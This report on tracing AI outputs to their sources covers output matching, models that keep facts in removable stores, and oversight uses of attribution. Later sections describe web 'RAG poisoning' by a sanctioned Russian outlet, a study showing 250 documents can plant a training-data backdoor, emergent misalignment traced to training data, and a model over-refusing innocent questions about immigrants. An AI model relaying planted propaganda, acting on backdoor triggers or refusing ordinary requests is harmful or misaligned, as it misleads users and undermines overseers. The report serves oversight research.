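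They also put the questions in less direct ways, for instance by surrounding them with irrelevant text. The table gives the percentage of successes, averaged over the nine models:

| How the question was put | Best existing search method | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| With many words swapped for unrelated ones | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
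| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirectly | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

SteerFuse and ScoringModel are the researchers' own methods. SteerFuse combines ordinary text similarity with a measure of whether reading a document moves the model's internal state toward the answer. That measure added little, since the combination scored only two points higher on average than the better of its two parts. ScoringModel is a small network trained on answers paired with their correct articles, with the anti-documents as wrong choices.

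ScoringModel is the best of these methods, but it would be hard to use on a commercial model because an auditor would need answers whose sources were already known, and in practice those are missing. The collection it searched was also tiny compared with the 3.2 billion documents that OLMoTrace searches, yet its top ten results still left out the right article for nearly a quarter of the plain questions and more than four-fifths of the indirect ones.

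MinHash, the method that compared documents by their exact wording, did worst. It found the right article at most 0.1% of the time on the two models for which Li and colleagues list every method in their main results. This result may not apply to other kinds of output matching, because MinHash measures how much two texts overlap as a whole. A five-word answer can't overlap by more than 1% with an article of 500 distinct words, even if the article contains the entire answer. OLMoTrace looks for a passage inside a document, so it would not fail for that reason, although a very short answer gives it little to search for.

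A high rank means that a document in the collection supports the answer. Li and colleagues warn that it is "not a definitive causal claim about model training or generation". They present their methods as an aid for human reviewers, not a way to assign legal responsibility. Ai2 similarly warns users not to read OLMoTrace's matches as causes or even as citations.

### What matching misses

Exact matching depends on wording, and models mostly don't repeat their training text verbatim. Suppose an OLMo model answers that Shannon was born "on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan". OLMoTrace might highlight the phrase and list pages that contain it. A biography that gave the date as "30 April 1916" would not match, and neither would a page in German, even if the model had learned the date from one of them. Renaming the variables in code can also prevent a match.

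Matching is even harder when an answer combines sources. Shannon published his founding paper on information theory in July 1948, and a model can work out from that date and his birth date that he was 32. The training data may contain many pages with one date or the other but none that gives his age. Matching could find the two dates if the answer mentioned them, but not the subtraction. The same is true of most reasoning, which is a serious gap because people increasingly use models to produce work that isn't in any existing document.

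The length threshold also causes misses. At 150 characters, Copilot's check will miss a clever 100-character function that took its author a week to write. A lower threshold would catch that function, but it would also flag many standard lines that every programmer writes.

### What matching wrongly suggests

Matches on common text mean very little. In 2021, GitHub published a study of about 450,000 suggestions that Copilot had made to GitHub employees. An automatic search flagged 473 that overlapped with the training code, and only 41 remained after the researcher removed repeats and trivial cases such as standard lists. One of the 41 was the text of the GNU General Public License, which appeared about 700,000 times in the training data, so citing any one file that contained it as the source would be technically correct but useless.

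Even a real match may not identify the original source, because the same text can appear in many files. All 41 passages appeared in at least ten files, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred. The model presumably repeated them because it had seen them so often. OLMoTrace shows at most ten documents for each phrase, so for a widely copied passage the user sees only a few of the possible sources. Programmers also copy from one another, sometimes without the notice. Copilot's log may therefore point to someone who copied the code and show a licence that person had no right to grant, while the original author gets no credit.

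### Is a model with a matching tool more transparent?

Matching outputs against stored text makes a system more transparent about the text it has memorised. A match of several lines of code is very unlikely to be a coincidence unless the code is standard, so it is good evidence that the model learned the passage from one of the stored copies. This is more evidence than most citations in AI search provide, but it can't show which copy the model learned from. A match is much weaker evidence for short factual phrases, because a model can put together an ordinary sentence about Shannon that happens to exist elsewhere.

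If the index is complete, a search that finds no match for a sentence shows that the model did not copy it word for word from its training data. OLMoTrace can show this, but Copilot's check can't because its index leaves out private repositories, code hosted outside GitHub and anything its owner deleted before GitHub built the index.

Matching provides no information about the origin of output that doesn't match any stored text. More than 99% of Copilot's suggestions are of this kind, and a programmer who accepts one knows no more about its origin than before GitHub added the feature. This is acceptable for open-source licences, which require credit for copies and adaptations but not for general knowledge of how to program. It would be inadequate for a regulator who wanted to know where a model's factual claims come from. A rule that accepted output matching as sufficient would provide a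 useful check on copying but would let developers keep relying on parametric recall.

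## Models built to keep facts outside their weights

A stricter rule could require a source for every factual statement an AI system makes. To comply, a developer would have to keep facts out of the model's weights, store them separately with a link to each source, and make the model look them up. Adding a search to a finished model would not be enough, because the model could still state facts from memory that match no stored page. Researchers have built small models that follow parts of this design, but they are usually slower or produce worse output.

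### SILO: risky text in a removable store

In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) designed a model to limit copyright risk. They trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model on text that was safe to use and put riskier text, such as copyrighted books and news, in a datastore that the model retrieves from as it generates text. The model never trains on this riskier text, so deleting a work from the datastore removes the work's influence entirely.

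The researchers trained the main version on public-domain text, mostly legal documents, and on permissively licensed software. They had collected text under attribution licences, including Wikipedia, but left it out of the main version because it is unclear what crediting a source would mean for a trained model. They mention one interpretation under which every output would need a list of the sources that contributed most to it. This is a rare case of an attribution condition directly affecting what a model was trained on, though the model was only a research prototype.

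For each token of stored text, the datastore holds a numerical summary of the words before it, together with the token itself. When the model is about to write, software finds the stored contexts that most resemble the current one and looks at which tokens followed them. It then mixes that evidence with the model's own prediction:

$$P(y \mid x) = \lambda P_{LM}(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda) P_{kNN}(y \mid x).$$

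Here $x$ is the text so far and $y$ is a possible next token. $P_{LM}$ is the prediction from the weights, $P_{kNN}$ is the prediction from the stored contexts, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

This formula provides contributive attribution without rerunning anything. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.3, the weights give a word a 2% chance, and the stored contexts give it 90%. The word's total probability is $0.3 \times 0.02 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.636$, and 99% of it comes from the datastore.

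The source may still be useless as a citation. In one of the paper's examples, the model had to continue a passage from the sixth Harry Potter novel about a mass breakout from Azkaban, the wizards' prison. The closest stored context came from the fourth novel, where a character recalls who sent him there. That line helped the model produce the word "Azkaban", but it doesn't support the claim that anyone broke out.

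Min and colleagues compared SILO with Pythia, an open model of similar size that trained mostly on text with restrictive or unknown licences. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better:

| Test text | SILO, weights only | SILO with datastore | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 23.3 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
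| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| Copyrighted books | 19.3 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Average of eight kinds of text | 19.0 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

On average the datastore closed 91% of the gap with Pythia, whereas ordinary RAG closed 27%. Large gains on news and clinical notes raised the datastore's average, but on books it closed only 28% of the gap. Each kind of text had its own datastore of similar material, which a general assistant would not have. Pythia, the ordinary model, also improves with a datastore, so it keeps its lead when both models have one.

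Deleting books from the datastore removed most of their effect on the model's predictions. With the other six Harry Potter novels in the datastore, average perplexity on the remaining one was 12.9. Without them it rose to 16.5, close to the 17.4 the model had using only its weights.

Min and colleagues expected that keeping copyrighted text in a datastore would strengthen a fair use defence, although they warned that a developer might still need permission and that the system could copy from the datastore. Early US rulings weaken this argument because they suggest that training may be easier to defend than retrieval. A developer worried only about American copyright law might therefore train on copyrighted text instead of retrieving it.

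### Masking names during training

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, used software to replace the names of people, places, organisations and other named things in the training text with placeholders. A sentence about Claude Shannon would become something like "PERSON74 was born on April 30, 1916, in PLACE12". Each placeholder stands for the same name throughout one document but for different names in other documents, so the model can learn how biographies work without learning anything about Shannon.

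When someone uses the model, software replaces the names in the question and in any supplied documents with placeholders. The model answers using the placeholders, and the software then restores the names. Nearly every name in an answer must therefore have come from the question or the documents, which is a stronger guarantee than a citation gives. The guarantee has gaps because the software missed 10 to 13% of names in the training text, and it doesn't cover dates and numbers, which the researchers didn't replace.

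They trained pairs of models on the same text, one with masking and one without, and then fine-tuned both for each test. These are the scores, in percent, for a pair with 1.7 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text:

| Test | Evidence supplied | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA (simple facts) | No | 33.8 | 3.7 |
| LAMA | Yes | 38.9 | 45.6 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | No | 27.5 | 1.9 |
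| SQuAD | Yes | 49.8 | 56.7 |

The collapse without evidence is largely a result of the design, because a model that works in placeholders can hardly name a place that the question doesn't mention. The gain with evidence is more surprising, though part of it may arise because choosing among the few placeholders in a passage is easier than writing out a name. When the researchers gave a knowledgeless model ordinary, unmasked text, its score on a fact-checking test fell from 93.8 to 89.6, but they didn't report this comparison for LAMA or SQuAD. Some scores in the paper's appendix also don't match any of its main results, so small differences are weak evidence.

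The knowledgeless model kept its advantage when both models had to work from Wikipedia passages found by a search program. With 10 billion tokens of training text, it scored 44.9 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, against 35.7 for the ordinary model. The paper describes relative gains of 20 to 25% from this kind of retrieval. The two question-answering tests fit that range, but the gain on fact-checking was only about 6%.

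In another experiment, the models could decide whether to search. On Natural Questions, the knowledgeless model searched 56% of the time and the ordinary one 41%. The knowledgeless model's rate of unsupported answers was also lower, at 13.2% compared with 21.5%. So taking facts out of the weights makes a model more likely to search, but the knowledgeless model still skipped the search for 44% of questions, few of which it could have answered from memory.

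A company can't easily convert a model it already has. When Cohen and colleagues continued training an ordinary model on masked text, its average score without evidence fell only from 34.1 to 28.5. A model trained on masked text from the start scored 2.9. With only half the names masked from the start, the score was 20.9, so the masking needs to be thorough and start early.

### Copying facts from a store

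Another approach leaves the names in the training text but never rewards the model for remembering facts. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) introduced it with a database of simple relations extracted from text. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, extended it to facts in any wording. Their method works as follows:

1. A large commercial model marks the facts in a sample of documents, and smaller programs learn to mark the rest. A fact is a short stretch of text, such as a date.
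2. The new model trains on the documents, but the marked facts don't count toward its loss.
3. Where a fact belongs, the model learns to write a marker instead. Its internal state at the marker serves as the search query.
4. Software copies the best match from the store into the text, and the model continues from there.

The second step is a small change to the usual training formula:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \notin M} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

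Ordinary training adds up the model's errors in predicting each token $x_t$ from the tokens before it. Here the sum leaves out the set $M$ of tokens inside marked facts, so training does not reward memorising them.

Each entry in the store is linked to the document it came from. If the model wrote "Claude Shannon was born on" and then the marker, the store could supply "April 30, 1916" along with the source page. The model doesn't choose a citation separately, so it can't attach a page that played no part in the answer. But the search can return somebody else's birth date, and the link would then lead to a real page about the wrong person. The model can also write a fact without using the marker, for instance where the marking programs missed similar facts in training.

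Feldman and colleagues trained models with up to 360 million parameters and built stores of up to 2.2 billion facts. The larger model predicted text better than an ordinary model of the same size that had trained on 40 times as much data. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, it scored about as well as GPT-4o mini and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is a strong result for such a small model, but it reflects how much a good store can help with short factual answers and isn't evidence of similar ability on other tasks.

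Storing facts in a separate memory doesn't always make them traceable. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) trains a separate memory that developers could swap or reuse, but that memory is a neural network, so facts in it are as hard to trace as facts in any other weights. *KARLA* (2026) would suit an auditor better because it trains a model to answer from a knowledge base that the user already has and can inspect.

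### Pleias-RAG

The French company Pleias built its models for customers who need to check answers. *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them, with about 350 million and 1 billion parameters. Both started from models that Pleias had trained on public-domain and permissively licensed text. Pleias then trained them further on 3.1 million artificial search tasks, each with a question and up to ten excerpts. To teach the models to decline, about 5% of the tasks paired a question with unrelated excerpts.

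A Pleias-RAG model analyses the question, judges whether the supplied sources can answer it, and then writes an answer with a quotation after each claim. Langlais and colleagues had the model write its own quotations partly because the passages that Anthropic's citation feature returns can run to a whole paragraph. They don't report how often the model's quotations fail to match the sources, although software could easily measure this. They suggest using such a check as a reward in later training.

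The design does not remove facts from the weights. The models learned from about two trillion tokens of text, and further training taught them to answer only from the supplied sources. They sometimes fail to do this. When the model was asked who the chess player Magnus Carlsen's wife is, and the sources never mentioned her, it gave general biographical information about him when it should have declined to answer. It can also handle only 4,096 tokens at once, which limits how many sources it can read.

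On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from two documents, the Pleias models were competitive with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The paper also prints two answers from the smaller model to questions that two much larger models had failed. Both contain false claims:

- One question asked for the 2011 population of the village at the end of a road called the A5117. The model gave the right figure, 4,972, but in the same sentence it stated that the village had a population of 5,117, which is the number of the road. The quotation it attached to that claim was about the road's route.
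- The other asked who first recorded the song "Act Naturally". The model answered Lennon and McCartney, and supported this with a quotation that names Buck Owens.

The paper presents the second answer as a success. This casts some doubt on its scores, because another language model did the grading. But anyone who reads the quotations can easily see both mistakes.

Small models can run on cheap hardware. According to Langlais and colleagues, Pleias-RAG runs on a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer, as a legal assistant for people who work with victims of sexual violence in Ukraine and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

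### Attribution-based control

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to analyse data without taking it from its owners, proposes a further step, attribution-based control, in the position paper *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*. Users would choose which sources an answer relies on, and the owners of those sources would choose which answers to support. A hospital, for example, could let its records inform medical research and refuse all other uses.

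The paper attributes the present lack of control to the way training adds together the effects of many documents in the same weights. Those effects can't then be separated, just as no one can tell whether a total of 7 came from 1 and 6 or from 2 and 5. OpenMined would therefore put only common knowledge, such as grammar and logic, into shared weights, and keep the rest in separate parts that each owner controls. To sort one from the other, it suggests differential privacy, which limits how much any single source can affect a result and adds noise to hide the remaining effect. This preserves patterns that appear in many sources but not details from only one. The system would then query the owners' data over a network, using cryptography to prevent copying.

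The sorting step has a problem with famous facts. The paper gives the capital of France as an example of knowledge that belongs to particular sources, but so many sources mention it that the filter would probably let it into the shared weights. Shannon's birth date might get through too. People could then be unable to trace the facts they ask about most.

OpenMined did not build such a system for the paper, which lists three assumptions that still need testing, including whether a network can separate common knowledge from knowledge specific to a source. The paper's evidence comes from earlier work on the components. RETRO, a model with 7.5 billion parameters and a large text database, performed as well as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Another method kept its sources separate and was tested on recognising handwritten digits, a very different task from answering questions. It was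 98.5% accurate, compared with 99.2% without privacy protection.

OpenMined's *The missing layer for collective intelligence* describes Syft, a network for computing across data that stays with its owners, which includes a part for publishers. Syft could provide the controls on access, but it wouldn't show that a developer can divide a model's knowledge by source. For now, the framework is better described as a plausible plan, though the July post from Creative Commons, which OpenMined's Irina Bejan co-wrote, presents it as a demonstration of how systems could handle attribution.

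### Can facts be separated from skill?

One objection is that a model learns language and facts together, so removing one damages the other. SILO provides some evidence for this. When Min and colleagues replaced SILO's weights with Pythia's and kept the same datastore, performance improved a lot, but replacing only the part that compares contexts made little difference. Having novels in the datastore evidently did not replace the benefit of training on them.

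Names seem easier to remove. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, a knowledgeless model averaged 65.8 and its ordinary counterpart 64.4. Masking names still leaves many other facts in the weights, such as the boiling point of water. Cohen and colleagues didn't try to remove those, but a rule for every factual statement would cover them too.

The evidence on reasoning is mixed, and none of it directly measures how much reasoning depends on stored facts. *HRM-Text* (2026) reports strong mathematics scores from a compact model that had memorised relatively little, and proposes, but does not yet build, an outside store to pair with such models. But *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) gave a model worked reasoning to look up and got mixed results when the model had probably already trained on similar material. Reasoning methods may work well when stored in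 the weights. Stored knowledge also helps a model decide what to look up, just as a doctor must have heard of a disease to search for it.

In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the trade-off more systematically by training models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens and giving them text stores of different sizes. Retrieval made the right answer more probable mainly for small, lightly trained models. On multiple-choice tests, though, it raised accuracy more for larger models with more training, which suggests that what a model has learned helps it use the text it retrieves. A modest store of one token per parameter typically gave 91% of the largest gain the researchers saw.

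Letting models retrieve documents they had already trained on preserved 72 to 92% of the gain from retrieving new ones. A company can therefore get most of the benefit of retrieval while training on everything, which is probably the biggest obstacle to designs that keep facts out of the weights. These designs make answers easier to trace, but a company that cares mainly about performance has little reason to use them.

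### Delay and failed searches

Looking up facts slows text generation. On one graphics processor, SILO generated about 1,829 tokens a second from its weights alone, but only 27 with its full datastore, even using a faster and less thorough search than in the main experiments. The ordinary RAG version generated about 420. Min and colleagues warn that their machine had slow storage, so the slowdown could be much smaller on other machines. Co-LMLM should slow down less because it searches only where it needs a fact, and each search adds one generation step plus the time to find and read the result.

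Searches also sometimes miss the right passage. In the fact-checking experiment, the knowledgeless model scored 89.4 when the right passage was among those retrieved and 62.7 when it wasn't. The ordinary model scored lower in both cases, at 86.1 and 54.3, so its memory didn't make up for the missing passage in this test. Cohen and colleagues concede that an ordinary model may still do better when retrieval fails completely. It could also answer sooner when the facts are stable and well known.

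### Has a leading developer adopted such a design?

Leading developers disclose too little about their training for outsiders to rule out that they try to keep facts outside the weights, but their products clearly still store many facts in them. Claude, for example, is meant to answer questions about established facts without searching, which a model without stored facts could not do. At least one leading laboratory has studied how to combine a model with a large store of text. Google's DeepMind developed RETRO to improve a model's predictions this way, but didn't try to stop the model from memorising facts.

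The reasons that researchers give for these designs vary:

| Design | Largest model | What limits recall | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| SILO | 1.3 billion parameters | Risky text stays out of training | Copyright and privacy risk |
| Knowledgeless models | 3 billion | Masked names | More reliable answers |
| Co-LMLM | 360 million | No reward for remembering facts | Better small models, control and transparency |
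| Pleias-RAG | About 1 billion | Small size and trained habit | Answers that customers can verify |
| Attribution-based control | None built for the paper | A privacy filter, in theory | Access to data that owners now withhold |

Crediting sources is a stated benefit of several of these designs, but none was built mainly to meet a legal or contractual duty to do so. SILO comes closest, because its researchers kept attribution-licensed text out of the main model. Pleias was responding to a related need, because its customers in regulated industries have to show where an answer came from.

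Scale is another deterrent. Cohen and colleagues trained on at most 20 billion tokens, while the developers of Qwen2.5, an open model from 2024, used 18 trillion, 900 times as many. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not hold at that scale. Because further training removes so few of the facts a model already has, a company would have to train a large model from scratch to find out.

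## What source tracing lets an overseer check

When an AI system goes wrong, retrieval traces and training data attribution can both help an overseer work out what caused the problem and how to fix it. Anyone who sees a product's links has part of its retrieval trace, but usually only the developer can run training data attribution.

| Task | Retrieval trace | Training data attribution |
|---|---|---|
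| Find the source of a false statement | Shows the pages fetched, but not whether the model used them | Ranks training documents by estimated influence, but many don't state the claim |
| Remove or correct a source | Shows which page to block or fix, but not what else supports the claim | Suggests what to leave out, but the developer has to retrain |
| Detect planted material | Shows a planted page that the model fetched, but not who planted it or why | Could find planted documents, but only after someone sees their effect |
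| Explain bad behaviour | Shows what the model read, but not why it acted as it did | Can show which examples strengthened a trait, but not when the trait will appear |

### A sanctioned outlet in the citations

In July 2026 the British think tank Demos reported that AI models were citing the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outlet under EU and US sanctions. The outlet presents itself as a human rights organisation. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021.

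Miller, Perry and Devine, in *GEO for Geopolitics*, took 50 claims from ten of the outlet's articles and wrote questions about them in English, French and German. They put the questions to five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Mistral, and collected 3,000 answers. All five models cited the outlet favourably. Nilsson-Julien, in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, gives the overall results:

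- 16.6% of answers endorsed the outlet's claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate;
- 30.9% discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions;
- 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini cited an article from the outlet as evidence for one claim, that Ukraine was using the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products.

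Demos found this without the companies' logs because the answers contained links. Without the links, a reader could still have recognised the claims as false, but would have struggled to connect them to a sanctioned organisation, and that connection can have legal consequences. Reporters Without Borders (RSF) ran similar tests in June and August, and found that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok would summarise and link to articles from RT and Sputnik, two Russian state outlets that the EU has blocked. RSF then asked the EU to investigate OpenAI and to start infringement proceedings over the other chatbots, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

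The Demos percentages are a poor guide to what ordinary users see, because the researchers built every question around a propaganda claim. In 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found Kremlin-attributed sources in almost a quarter of answers to questions designed to elicit pro-Russian views, but in just over 10% of answers to neutral ones. OpenAI also told Nilsson-Julien that it had retired the model Demos tested, which had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT.

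flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a scathing blog post about the report, objects that Demos did not check whether the models had fetched the claims or remembered them from training. This is a fair criticism, and it affects the remedy, since blocking a website does nothing about a claim the model already knows. But it doesn't undermine the finding that the products were sending readers to a sanctioned outlet.

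Links also reveal only some of the sources. Desmarais reported that in the ISD tests, Gemini sometimes didn't link to the sources it was using. The Global Disinformation Index brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes a similar problem with Claude Sonnet 5. The model searched the web in two ways, and only one produced citations. The researchers had to read the text of the answers to work out which sources it had used.

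An auditor who checks answers only in English can also miss sources that appear when the system is used in another language. Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* found Russian state or state-linked media in the search results for 14 of 98 answers in Russian and for none of the matching answers in English.

A false statement that comes from a model's weights has no link to a source. Policy Genome asked Qwen3.7 Plus, with web search off, why Romania had annulled the first round of its 2024 presidential election. In two of three test rounds, the model confirmed the annulment in Russian but denied it in English and Romanian. An overseer can see the contradiction but has no source page to check. Finding the cause would require ranking training documents by their influence on the answers, and the top results might be about Romanian elections in general.

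### Blocking a page or retraining a model

Once an overseer knows which page misled a system, the owner can correct the page or the AI company can stop fetching it. GDI tested the second option on what researchers call data voids, topics that Kremlin-aligned sites cover and mainstream news outlets mostly don't. One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. On questions about contested or false claims, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated the claim in about 70% of 128 answers, though Claude was much more likely to challenge it.

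GDI then gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude and compared 34 pairs of answers. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the list and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed (10 and 13 of 34), and the sample was too small to show an effect either way. Other sites may have carried the same story, or the model may have taken it from the question. An overseer who checked only the retrieval trace would have seen that the block worked and thought the problem was solved.

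Blocking bad sources also works better when good ones are available. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a US think tank, points out that news sites in democracies often have paywalls or block AI crawlers, while state media from Russia, China, Qatar and Turkey are free to read. Opt-out rules like the UK's may therefore have the awkward side effect of leading AI systems to use less reliable sources when reputable publishers opt out of retrieval.

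A developer can't correct a training document in the same way, because the model has already learned from it. The developer can use influence scores to help decide what to remove before the next training run, but removing it may change little, as in the toxicity experiment that Matlin and colleagues describe.

### Planted pages and poisoned training data

Miller and his co-authors use the term "RAG poisoning" for planting material on the web so that AI systems will retrieve it. A planted page has to stay online to be useful, so investigators can find it, archive it and look for others like it. Miller (2026) reports in *AI Manipulation* that the models in the Demos test cited the outlet's content through 437 different links on a network of connected sites. An answer with five citations could therefore rest on a single source. A retrieval trace would list the five pages, but a person would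 still have to discover that their content came from the same source.

Showing that somebody planted the pages for AI systems is harder. On 98% of the pages Demos audited, a setting lets AI crawlers extract unlimited text, and Miller counts this as evidence of planting. flyingpenguin replies that a standard plugin for WordPress, the popular website software, adds the setting automatically, and that Demos's own website has it. The setting is therefore weak evidence of intent.

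In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) offer a less sinister explanation, that chatbots cite such sites mainly because better coverage is missing. They gave four chatbots 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reports their finding that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. Both explanations could be true, since propagandists can publish pages on topics that nobody else covers.

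Outsiders can find much less when someone plants material in training data. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 malicious documents were enough to create a backdoor in all of them. The backdoor in these models was fairly harmless, since the trigger only made them write gibberish.

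The number of documents needed to poison a model stayed about the same across model sizes, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Current commercial models are much bigger than any in the study, so the exact number may not apply to them.

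Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger. The EU's required summary of training content is too coarse to reveal one. If someone discovered the trigger, an influence ranking could plausibly identify the documents that planted the backdoor, since little else in the data would have taught the model to respond that way. But attribution can only start once somebody has seen the behaviour. Planted web pages, by contrast, can show up in the links of ordinary answers, as they did for Demos.

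### Tracing a trait to its training data

Developers often want to explain a general tendency, such as flattery or malice, and a single answer is a poor starting point for that. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommended a weapon in response to a question about revenge. The answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions linked the answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

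Their alternative is to trace the trait itself. Researchers can often find a direction $v$ in a model's internal state that corresponds to a trait, such as "evil". If $a(x)$ is the internal state while the model processes a text $x$, the strength of the trait is

$$f_v(x) = v \cdot a(x).$$

Concept Influence estimates how much each training example raised or lowered this number. An ordinary influence function would instead estimate the example's effect on the probability of one particular answer. For the revenge question, Concept Influence pointed to training data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

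Kowal and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data makes it behave badly in general. They used four datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and incorrect mathematics. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples by influence on the trait, removed some and trained again. Another model then scored the retrained model for "evil" from 0 to 100.

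Removing the highest-ranked examples lowered the score substantially in every setting. Training on only the top 10 to 20% could produce a model more "evil" than one trained on the whole dataset. For insecure code, training on the whole dataset gave a score of about 1, while training on the selected examples gave a score about ten times higher. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible-looking list of documents, because the researchers changed the data and saw the model's behaviour change.

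The method takes about 20 minutes for 1,000 examples, which is no faster than ordinary influence functions. A shortcut that measures how strongly each training example activates the direction $v$ took 57 seconds. It worked well when the bad data resembled the bad behaviour but sometimes failed completely on the mathematics mistakes, which contain nothing that looks evil.

The shortcut did best on a real collection of assistant conversations. Training on all of the data raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% ranked safest also gave 67 for following instructions, with an "evil" score of 0.8. The differences in "evil" score are small on a 100-point scale, and some of the improvement may come from training on less data, since harm generally rose with the amount.

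Other researchers have traced such traits back to pretraining. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, identified internal features that fine-tuning on bad data strengthens, including ones related to deception and manipulation. Turning up individual features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models returned their behaviour to nearly normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. These experiments show that the features affect behaviour, but testing whether the stories created the features would require training a model without those stories.

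Attribution can also explain excessive caution. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces a model's refusals to individual training examples. One internal feature responded to requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups. The example that did most to link this feature with refusal paired the request "Identify the reasons why someone cannot speak English" with a refusal. A developer whose model refused innocent questions about immigrants could start by reviewing that example.

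Some behaviour may have no source that anyone could remove. Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge that a model can acquire a property by combining what it learned from many examples, so no set of documents isolates it. In reinforcement learning, the model also learns partly from its own attempts at a task, which no outside author wrote. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) examines the limits of attribution in this kind of training.

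### Do users open the links?

Most users say they don't click through to the sources in AI answers. The market research firm Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in the UK for the Association of Online Publishers, a trade body. Only 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in an answer, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). Some people didn't click because the answer seemed sufficient, and others asked the chatbot more questions instead.

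Even these figures probably overstate how much people check. They are based on what people said they would do, and TollBit measured far lower click-through rates, though the two aren't directly comparable. People also click for reasons other than doubt, such as wanting to read more.

Citations can be useful even if few people open them, because one careful reader can find an error that affects thousands. But that reader needs somewhere to report it, and the UK's order to Google doesn't require a complaints process.

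### Accountability and unearned trust

The FDD memo argues that US government agencies should demand transparency about citation patterns when they buy AI systems, and that citation integrity should be "a core component of AI safety frameworks". The Demos and RSF investigations support this view. Small organisations with no special access found that major products were relaying sanctioned propaganda, and they could identify the source pages. RSF could also point to Meta AI, which refused the same requests, as proof that the other companies could do better. Source tracing therefore improves accountability for factual errors that come from documents.

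The opposing view is that safety oversight is mostly concerned with other failures, such as a model deceiving people, pursuing goals its developers never intended or reasoning its way to a harmful action. An AI agent can read only accurate pages, cite them all correctly and still do something dangerous. Even a complete list of training sources might give no warning. An auditor who saw "school mathematics problems" on the list would have little reason to worry, but one way Kowal and colleagues produced "evil" behaviour was by fine-tuning on mathematics with mistakes. Auditors could use their method to investigate this kind of problem, but it uses the model's internals and training data, which attribution duties don't require a company to open to auditors.

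Citations could also make oversight worse if they persuade people to trust answers they haven't checked. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports that in the same Ipsos survey, more than 90% of people trusted an AI answer that cited a source they completely trusted, compared with about 25% for a neutral source and 10% for one they completely distrusted. AOP's members benefit from the idea that their brands make AI answers more credible, but the pattern is believable. Trusting an answer because of its source is also reasonable, as long as the cited page supports the answer. But when a chatbot cites a respected newspaper for something the paper never reported, this trust misleads people, and most of them won't open the link to find out.

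The survey also suggests that a link to a source people distrust works as a warning. But this protects only readers who recognise the source, and few would be suspicious of a name like the Foundation to Battle Injustice.
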